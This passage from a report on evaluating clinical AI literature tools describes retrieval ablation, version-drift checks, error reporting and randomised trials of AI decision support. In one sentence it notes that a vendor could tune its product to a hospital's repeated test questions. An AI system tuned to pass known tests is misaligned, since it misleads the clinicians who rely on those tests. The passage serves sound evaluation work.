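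### Measuring what retrieval adds

A hospital that builds its own system can turn off the search and run the same questions again with the same model and settings. Kim and colleagues used this design when they found more false statements with retrieval than without it. The most useful results are how many wrong answers retrieval corrected and how many right answers it made wrong. If it corrected 15 and made 13 wrong, overall accuracy would hardly change, but the hospital would have 13 failures to investigate.

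It also helps to separate the facts the search found from those it missed. When Kim and colleagues' search found no support for must-have facts, Llama-3.1-8B included 39.4% of them in its answers, down from 46.7% without retrieval. A hospital that sees this pattern should probably improve its search before paying for a better model.

Customers can rarely turn off the search in a commercial product, but a hospital can compare the product with what its clinicians use now. This comparison shows whether switching would help, but not whether the search is the reason. Graders can record whether each answer is correct, what it leaves out, whether the sources support the sentences that would change a decision, and whether the tool declines to answer when it should. Testers should also ask some questions three times, because a tool that is right only two times out of three could pass a test that asks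 each question once.

### Catching changes after adoption

A vendor can change the model, the document collection or the built-in instructions without telling anyone. OpenEvidence released new models to clinicians in September 2026, so a hospital that tested it in June may now be using a substantially different product. A contract can require notice of major changes and a version number on every answer, but a hospital using a free tool may have little bargaining power.

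The hospital can rerun a fixed set of questions to detect for itself when the tool's answers have changed. It might choose 60 from the original test, covering all five labels, and run them twice on the same day to see how much the answers vary when the tool hasn't changed. Suppose four answers switch between right and wrong. If five switch when staff rerun the 60 questions a month later, that is probably ordinary variation. If 15 switch, 12 of them from right to wrong, the hospital should repeat the full test.

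A set this small can reveal a broken search or frequent new refusals, but not a rise in serious errors from 1% to 3%, which would add only about one error. The reference answers also need regular review, because a new trial may justify a changed answer. The vendor can see the questions in its logs and might tune the product to them, so the hospital should replace some of the questions each time.

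Clinicians also need an easy way to report errors, ideally a button that saves the question, the answer, its links and the time. A pharmacist or physician can then review each report and warn other users if necessary. The number of reports is not a reliable measure of the error rate, because people report only the errors they notice, and omissions are easy to miss. Grading a random sample of real answers each month would help measure the errors that go unreported.

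### Trials of decisions and patient outcomes

Grading can show that an answer is good, but not that clinicians will act on it or that patients will benefit. To find that out, researchers can randomly give some clinicians the tool, leave the others with their usual resources, and compare the two groups' decisions and their patients' health. They should usually randomise clinicians instead of patients, because a doctor who learns something from the tool will apply that knowledge to later patients, including any in the comparison group.

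Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a completed trial of this kind, the 16-clinic one mentioned earlier, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes it as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. GPT-4o read the notes of clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. It did not search the literature. The researchers randomised 103 officers, who saw 9,691 enrolled patients in 2025.

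The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401.

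In the trial, clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high as those of clinicians without it. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of those cases and partly in another 57.3%.

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Reliably detecting a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.5%, would take about 32,000 patients, based on the usual sample-size formula and the researchers' allowance for similarity among one clinician's patients. The researchers estimate that detecting an effect on rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000. They also note that their result applies to one version of the model. OpenAI had released several newer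 models by the time the trial was published in 2026.

Not everyone thinks a literature tool needs such a trial. Adam Rodman told Spichak that he regards OpenEvidence and UpToDate as reference materials, which nobody expects to affect patient outcomes by themselves. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, said there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improve outcomes. These views are compatible, since a hospital can reasonably adopt a lookup tool after testing its answers but shouldn't claim on that basis that the tool improves patient outcomes.

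The trials of literature tools completed or registered so far are small and measure answers or decisions:

- Castano Villegas, Monsalve and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Validation of Arkangel AI*, report that practising physicians gave more valid answers when they searched with an evidence-based assistant, in about the same time.
- The Montefiore trial of OpenEvidence against GPT-4 finished in December 2025, according to Tundra Space's *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*. Each physician worked through written cases in a single 90-minute video session, according to Veeva. It has no group without AI, so it can't show whether either tool is better than none.
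- At Cambridge Health Alliance in Massachusetts, about 20 trainee doctors use OpenEvidence for real patients, write down their conclusion, consult a standard reference and record whether they changed their mind. The study, listed by Syfrah, isn't randomised, but other hospitals could copy it cheaply.

The largest planned trial involves a general model, ChatGPT-5. MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes* describes a plan to randomise 1,000 intensive-care patients and give the medical team the model's advice for half of them. Reviewers who don't know which patients were in the advice group will count medical errors, and the trial will record deaths within 90 days. If 25% of patients normally die in that time, a trial of this size could reliably detect an improvement only if the death rate fell to about 18% or lower. The same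 doctors may treat patients in both groups, so what they learn from the advice could improve care in the comparison group and make any benefit look smaller.

A trial of OpenEvidence in the United States would have a similar problem, because any verified clinician can use it free on a phone and researchers would struggle to stop the comparison group from using it. They could instead connect it to the health record one department at a time, in random order. That would measure the effect of easier access, which is closer to what a hospital is deciding.
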